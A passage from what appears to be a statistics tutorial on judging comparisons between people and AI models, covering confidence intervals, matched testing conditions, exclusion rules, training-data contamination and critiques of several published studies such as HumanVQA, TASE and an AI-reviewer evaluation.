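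Requiring that two confidence intervals not overlap is also too strict a test for a difference. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 2 points and are 6 points apart, their 95% intervals overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points and excludes zero.

Using the interval for the difference itself solves this problem, and a Bayesian regression provides that interval with little extra work. The analyst subtracts the human average from the AI model's average in every posterior draw and calculates the share of differences that fall within the margin. In the sparse variant, with a flat prior, the probability that people and the AI model are within 5 points of each other is only about 21%.

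## Judging whether a published comparison is credible

The standard errors and intervals so far assume that people and the AI model took the same test under comparable conditions. Readers can't tell from the answers alone whether they did. If the conditions differed, β₁, the group difference, also includes the effect of those conditions.

Suppose unclear instructions lowered every participant's score in the example by 5 percentage points. With good instructions, people would average 75%, and the AI model's lead would be 5 points instead of 10. The standard error would be about 2.9 points either way, because lowering every score equally doesn't change the variation between participants. Recruiting 1,000 participants with the same unclear instructions would narrow the interval, but the estimated lead would still be 5 points too high.

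A credible comparison therefore needs several things that no regression can supply:

- Both groups answer the same items, with the same instructions, answer format and scoring.
- The people understand the task and have a reason to try.
- The researchers define the population that the people come from.
- The same rules decide which people and which model answers to exclude.
- The items were not in the AI model's training data.

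### How viewing conditions change the human score

HumanVQA shows how much the first requirement matters. Kang and colleagues took 96 questions about images from each of ten benchmark sets, 960 in all, and reduced each question to two answer options. They tested 20 AI models and 153 people, who gave 35,136 answers. Of these people, 100 took the main test online, 20 took it in a laboratory, and 33 took a version with the original answer options. (By coincidence, 153 is also the number of people who started the main online study.)

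Participants saw some images for 80 milliseconds, long enough to get the gist of a scene but usually too short to move their eyes. They could look at other images for as long as they liked. The question appeared either before the image or only after it.

| What people saw | Human accuracy | Models with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Image for 80 ms, then the question | 66.9% | 13 of 20 |
| Question, then image for 80 ms | 68.7% | 13 of 20 |
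| Image without a time limit, then the question | 75.8% | 7 of 20 |
| Question, then image without a time limit | 81.0% | 6 of 20 |

The items and the models' answers are the same in every row. Changing only what people saw moved their accuracy by 14.0 points (95% interval 12.5 to 15.6), and by 24 points on one of the benchmarks. A paper could report that most models beat people if it used the first row, or the opposite if it used the last.

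The counts of 13 and 6 are approximate because they come from comparing averages without a statistical test. Two of the six models in the last row, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-3B, lead people by only about 2.5 points. That is roughly two standard errors when generalizing to other items of this kind, so another sample of items could easily change the count.

The answer format had an even larger effect. On 192 items, restoring the original two to five options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. Researchers who gave people two options and the models four or five would find a large human advantage caused only by the difference in format.

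Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and setting no time limit, since this is closest to how AI models take the test. Even then, people may be able to score higher than the study shows. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in high-resolution images, people scored 60.6% in the best condition, where guessing would give 50%, but the published human score for the full benchmark is 98.95%. HumanVQA's images were at most 6.7 inches wide and participants couldn't zoom in, so some details were probably too small to see. Display size may therefore partly explain why six models beat people.

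Asking an AI model to imitate people under each condition does not solve the problem. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each condition, for example after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points between conditions, while people's varied by 14.

### What benchmark reports leave out

Readers can rarely check such details. Kang and colleagues examined the reports for 101 benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a collection of tests for models that answer questions about images. They used GPT-4o to locate the relevant passages and then checked every entry themselves.

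| What the report contains | Reports |
|---|---|
| No human score or other human baseline | 52 |
| A human baseline without the number of participants | 28 |
| A human baseline with the number of participants | 21 |
| A time limit for the people | 1 |
| The screen resolution | 1 |

Forty-seven reports give a numerical human score, and 40 of those scores are above 70%. Kang and colleagues point out that missing details do not show that the original studies were careless. But without the viewing conditions, a reader can't tell which row of the first table a human score belongs to, and so can't say whether an AI model that scores 75% does better or worse than people.

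### When only the people had practice

Instructions and practice can reverse the result of a comparison. Earlier studies tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as one that begins "The dancers that the boy near the trees". The next verb has to agree with "boy", although the other two nouns are plural. On the hardest of these sentences, language models chose the right verb less often than chance, while people did better.

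Lampinen pointed out in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) that the people had done 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer. The language models had received only the beginning of each test sentence, with no instructions or examples.

Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Without examples, it also did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. With two grammatical sentences in front of each question, it made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight, its error rate was below 10% throughout. The examples shared no nouns or verbs with the test sentences. A version one tenth the size also did better than people.

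A likely explanation is that a language model continues text in the style of its training data, which includes many ungrammatical sentences from the internet. The examples make correct grammar a more likely continuation. People don't need these examples because they know they are in an experiment and that the researcher wants correct answers.

Practice seems to have mattered for people too. When Lampinen reanalysed the human data, people were close to chance on their first encounters with the hardest sentences, even after the 40 practice trials.

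The new comparison still isn't fully matched. The people were tested in Italian and the language models in English. People could also report an error at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the models had to choose a verb immediately. Lampinen's results are therefore strong evidence against the earlier conclusion that language models can't process such sentences, but weaker evidence that they process them better than people do.

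### Which people count, and who is left out

"People" usually means whoever the researchers could recruit. In HumanVQA's online study, participants were US residents who spoke fluent English and used a computer. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, which compares how people and AI models play two strategy games, participants were 18 to 36 years old and lived in the UK or volunteered through channels such as Oxford University's databases. A random effect cannot extend a study's results to groups it didn't sample, such as older people or experts.

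Attention checks help show whether people were trying. In HumanVQA, 84 of the 100 online participants passed all eight checks, and nobody failed more than two. Payment for good performance also helps, as in one of the strategy games, where participants could earn a bonus of up to £5.

Researchers usually remove people who didn't try, and they should apply the same standard to AI models. Kang and colleagues excluded a participant who typically answered within 0.1 seconds and scored close to chance. They also excluded InstructBLIP, an AI model that scored 52% where chance was 50%, because it might have failed to follow the instructions. But they dropped human trials without a valid key press, while counting invalid model answers as wrong. Each rule affected less than 0.2% of the answers, so the difference hardly matters.

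Unequal rules matter more when they affect many participants. In the mentalization study's rock-paper-scissors game, the main analysis excluded 13 of 185 people for missing too many rounds. The AI models couldn't miss a round, because they had no time limit and the software allowed only valid choices.

The same rule can also remove very different shares of the two groups. One analysis of this game measured how well players worked out their opponent's level of reasoning. It included only players whose own reasoning was estimated to be at the highest level, which kept 174 of 188 GPT-5 players but only 80 of 184 people. GPT-5 did better than these 80 people, who were probably among the best reasoners in the human sample. The selection is therefore unlikely to have created GPT-5's advantage, but the size of that advantage does not apply to people in general.

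### Items that the AI model has already seen

Suppose the AI model in our example had memorised 20 of the 100 items and got them all right, and got 75% of the other 80 right. Its overall score would still be 80%, but half of its 10-point lead would come from memory. The regression would show large item-by-group effects, but these could equally mean that the AI model is good at certain kinds of question.

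The best way to keep test items out of an AI model's training data is to write them after the data were collected. Lampinen's test sentences were written afterward, and a search of Chinchilla's training data found none of them. Few researchers can do such a search, because most AI companies don't publish their training data.

Kang and colleagues used older public benchmarks, but one of their experiments partly tests for memorisation. When they withheld the images, every AI model's accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%, with chance at 50%. The models had therefore not simply memorised which answer goes with which question, but they could still have memorised answers that they retrieve only when given the image too.

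### TASE and its three speakers per language

A comparison with good testing conditions is still not credible if its analysis misstates how much the data show. In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 language models on basic text skills in English, Chinese and Korean. The ten tasks include counting letters, sorting sentences by length and recognising characters drawn as a grid of dots. People averaged 89.2%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6%.

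The human scores come from three native speakers per language and 200 questions for each type of task. Suppose speakers differ as much as the participants in our example, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If we estimate the spread from all nine speakers, the 95% interval would extend about 8 points on each side of the overall human average and about 14 points on each side of the average for a single language.

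The overall gap of 24 points is therefore convincing, as are the gaps of 18 points in Chinese and 24 in Korean. In English, people scored 91.5% and o3 scored 86.7%, but three speakers are far too few to establish that difference.

Zhao and colleagues call human performance the upper bound for AI models, but in their own results o3 outscored people on riddles about the structure of words (52% to 46%) and on counting how often a word or character appears in a text (96% to 89%). Nine speakers are also too few to establish whether differences this small are real.

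To justify using only 200 questions, Zhao and colleagues ran *t*-tests and found *p*-values consistently above 0.05. They "accept the null hypothesis" and conclude that the sample accurately represents human performance. A non-significant result can't show this, for the same reason it can't show that two groups are equal.

The paper is also unclear about what the tests compared. According to the appendix, they compared people's scores on the 200 questions with the best models' scores on the full set. If so, the tests failed to detect the large gaps that are the paper's main finding, which would show only that they had very little power. The figure's caption instead says that the tests compared scores on the sample with scores on the full data set. That would be a reasonable check on the choice of questions, but it would not test whether three speakers are enough.

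The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues asked o1-mini to think step by step, its average rose from 24.6% to 37.3%. The main results come from prompts without this instruction, so they may understate what some of the models could do.

### AI reviewers and a sudden drop in the *p*-value

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. For each paper, they also chose the best and the worst human review.

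On average, 86.2% of the criticisms by GPT-5.2 were correct, compared with 92.3% for the top-rated human reviewer. A paired *t*-test on the per-paper differences gave *p* = 0.046. Kim and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to the individual ratings, with a random intercept for each paper, which gave *p* < 0.001. They attribute the lower *p*-value to the greater statistical power of analysing individual criticisms instead of averages.

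Most of the change probably comes from uncertainty that the regression leaves out. Some gain in power is also plausible, because the *t*-test gives every paper the same weight, whether GPT-5.2 made two criticisms of it or five, while a regression gives more weight to papers with more data.

The published counts allow a simple check. Of the ratings of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 384 were "correct" and 58 "incorrect". For the top-rated human reviewers, the numbers were 1,066 and 73. If all these ratings were independent, the standard error of the difference on the logit scale would be:

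√(1/384 + 1/58 + 1/1,066 + 1/73) = 0.186

The regression's standard error is only 0.149. Adding random intercepts to a logistic regression normally increases a coefficient's standard error.

The fitting method is the likely cause. Kim and colleagues used variational Bayes, a fast approximation that, in its common form, treats the uncertainty in each coefficient as independent of the others. The reported standard error of 0.149 is close to the 0.141 that GPT-5.2's ratings alone would give if the human reviewers' level were known exactly. The results also compare the best and worst human reviewers twice, once from each direction. One fit gives a difference of 0.968 with a standard error of 0.126, and the other gives 0.931 with a standard error of 0.106. An exact method would give the same values both times.

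The random effects are also incomplete:

- **Papers.** The regression has no random slope for papers, although the gap between GPT-5.2 and the human reviewer seems to vary from paper to paper. The gap per paper has a standard deviation of about 27 points, and noise in a handful of ratings per review would explain only about 20. The paired *t*-test allows for this variation.
- **Criticisms.** Two scientists rated the criticisms of 27 papers, and each of these criticisms enters the regression as two separate observations. The second rating is useful, but it is not a new criticism.
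- **Scientists.** The regression has no effect for the person who gave the rating. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) includes random intercepts for papers, journals and judges, and finds that ratings depend more on the judge than on the paper. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a scientist's general strictness mostly cancels out, because the same person rated all the reviews of a paper. A tendency to be stricter with AI reviews would not.

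A better specification for comparing two reviewers would be:

`correct ~ reviewer + (reviewer | paper) + (reviewer | scientist) + (1 | criticism)`

Since most scientists rated only two or three papers, there may not be enough data to estimate all these variances separately. In that case, the *t*-test's *p* = 0.046 is more trustworthy, though the test has the same problem with scientists. The evidence of lower correctness is therefore modest for GPT-5.2 alone. It is stronger for the other two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.5 (83.7%, *p* = 0.003) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (81.9%, *p* < 0.001).

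The study's best-known result is that a higher share of GPT-5.2's criticisms than of the top-rated human reviewer's were correct, significant and well supported (60.0% against 48.2%). The paired test gives *p* = 0.009 and an interval of 3 to 20 points for the difference. Multiplying the *p*-value by three, to correct for the three AI reviewers, gives 0.027, so the result holds up reasonably well.

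The difference in testing conditions is a greater concern. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support each one with quotations. The human reviewers had no such instructions, and one wrote 72 criticisms. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for AI, but it may have helped the AI reviewers, because a reviewer who lists only the five most important problems will have a higher share of significant ones. The scientists could probably recognise the AI reviews by their format. The data support the claim that GPT-5.2's short lists contained a higher share of useful criticisms than full human reviews, but they don't show which reviewer would do better with the same instructions.

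### Separate hierarchies for people and AI models

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* treats unequal variation more carefully. In one of its games, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The study fits several theories of how players learn from earlier rounds. Each player's parameters, such as a learning rate, come from a distribution for that player's group, with separate distributions for people and for each AI model.

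This is a good choice because it avoids pooling people and AI models towards each other. The estimated variance between the AI models' runs was close to zero in every group, as expected when most of the models ran at a temperature of 0. A shared variance would have made people look more alike than they are. The study also interprets the relationships between parameters and behaviour only for people, because runs with almost no variation provide little information about them.

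Separate fits don't directly estimate the difference between people and an AI model, so the analyst has to calculate it afterwards. The groups also had different priors for their averages, because the human prior gave unstable results for the AI models. Any comparison of parameters between groups should therefore include a check with other priors.

A theory can fit a group better than the other candidates and still describe that group's behaviour poorly. The theory that players consider how their own choices influence the opponent fitted both people and GPT-5 best, but simulations from the fitted theory show that this similarity is limited. People switched between working and shirking in 45.5% of rounds, and the simulation gave 47.9%. GPT-5 switched in 53.1%, but the simulation gave only 42.6%.

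For the rock-paper-scissors game, the study uses an ordinary mixed-effects model with one random intercept per player, `(1 | SubjectID)`. The 172 people each played against three opponents, while each of the 1,700 AI runs played against only one. Giving every run its own subject number is pseudoreplication if the claim extends beyond the AI models tested. It also means people and runs share one random-intercept variance, which is estimated mostly from the runs.

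GPT-5 outscored people by 1.58 standard deviations, with a *t* of 25.5. This lead would still be clear if the correct standard error were several times larger, so the data support the claim that GPT-5 scored higher than these people under these conditions.

The results don't show that GPT-5 is better at reasoning about other minds. The model had no time limit and received a written record of the last ten rounds before every move. People had three seconds and had to remember the earlier rounds. The study acknowledges that only the AI models had the record. Because every AI run had it and no person did, no regression can separate the effect of the record from the effect of being an AI model. A future study could give the record to half of the people and withhold it from half of the AI runs.

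### What researchers should report

Readers can spot many of these problems only if researchers describe their methods fully. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Most of its requirements would suit any comparison of people and AI models.

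When a report includes a human baseline, STREAM requires:

- who the people were and how the researchers recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI model's
- how the researchers elicited their performance, which covers matters such as instructions and incentives

A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. STREAM also asks for the number of items, the exact AI model version, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. Authors should state what evidence would have changed their conclusions and whether they committed to this in advance. For a human-model comparison, that commitment would include the claim, the smallest difference that matters and the planned random effects.

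Of the 101 benchmark reports in the audit, the 28 that include a human baseline but don't give the number of participants would probably fail the first requirement. Zhao and colleagues would do better, because they report the number of speakers and their backgrounds, although three speakers per language is very few. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. STREAM also doesn't specify which sources of error a measure of uncertainty should cover, so an interval based only on repeated runs could pass.

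### Questions to ask about any comparison

| Question | Error it detects |
|---|---|
| Who were the people, and how did the researchers recruit them? | Presenting a result about students or online workers as a result about people in general |
| Did both groups have the same items, instructions, examples, time, tools and answer format? | Mistaking a difference in testing conditions for a difference in ability |
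| Is there evidence that the people understood the task and tried? | Mistaking confusion or boredom for a lack of ability |
| Did the same exclusion and scoring rules apply to both groups, and what share of each did they remove? | Making one group look better by removing its failures |
| Could the items have been in the AI model's training data? | Mistaking memory for skill |
| Does the claim cover only the people, items and AI models in the study, or others like them? | Making a claim that is wider than the samples support |
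| How many people, items, prompts and AI models were there, regardless of the number of answers? | Pseudoreplication |
| Can the human-model gap vary between items in the analysis? | A standard error that is too small for a claim about items of this kind |
| Does the analysis account for everything that appears repeatedly, including raters and sessions? | Counting the same evidence more than once |
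| Do people and the AI model have separate variances? | Letting the larger group determine how much the smaller one seems to vary |
| Does any prior or random effect pull the human average towards the AI model's? | A human result that comes mostly from the AI model's data |
| Is the standard error plausible next to a simple calculation from the raw counts? | A failed fit or a poor approximation |
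| If a simpler analysis gives a much weaker result, do the authors explain why? | Mistaking missing random effects for greater power |
| How many comparisons did the researchers make? | Picking out a difference that arose by chance |
| How large is the difference compared with the spread between people? | Treating a significant but tiny difference as important |
| If the authors claim equality, does the interval for the difference lie within a margin they chose beforehand? | Mistaking weak evidence for equality |
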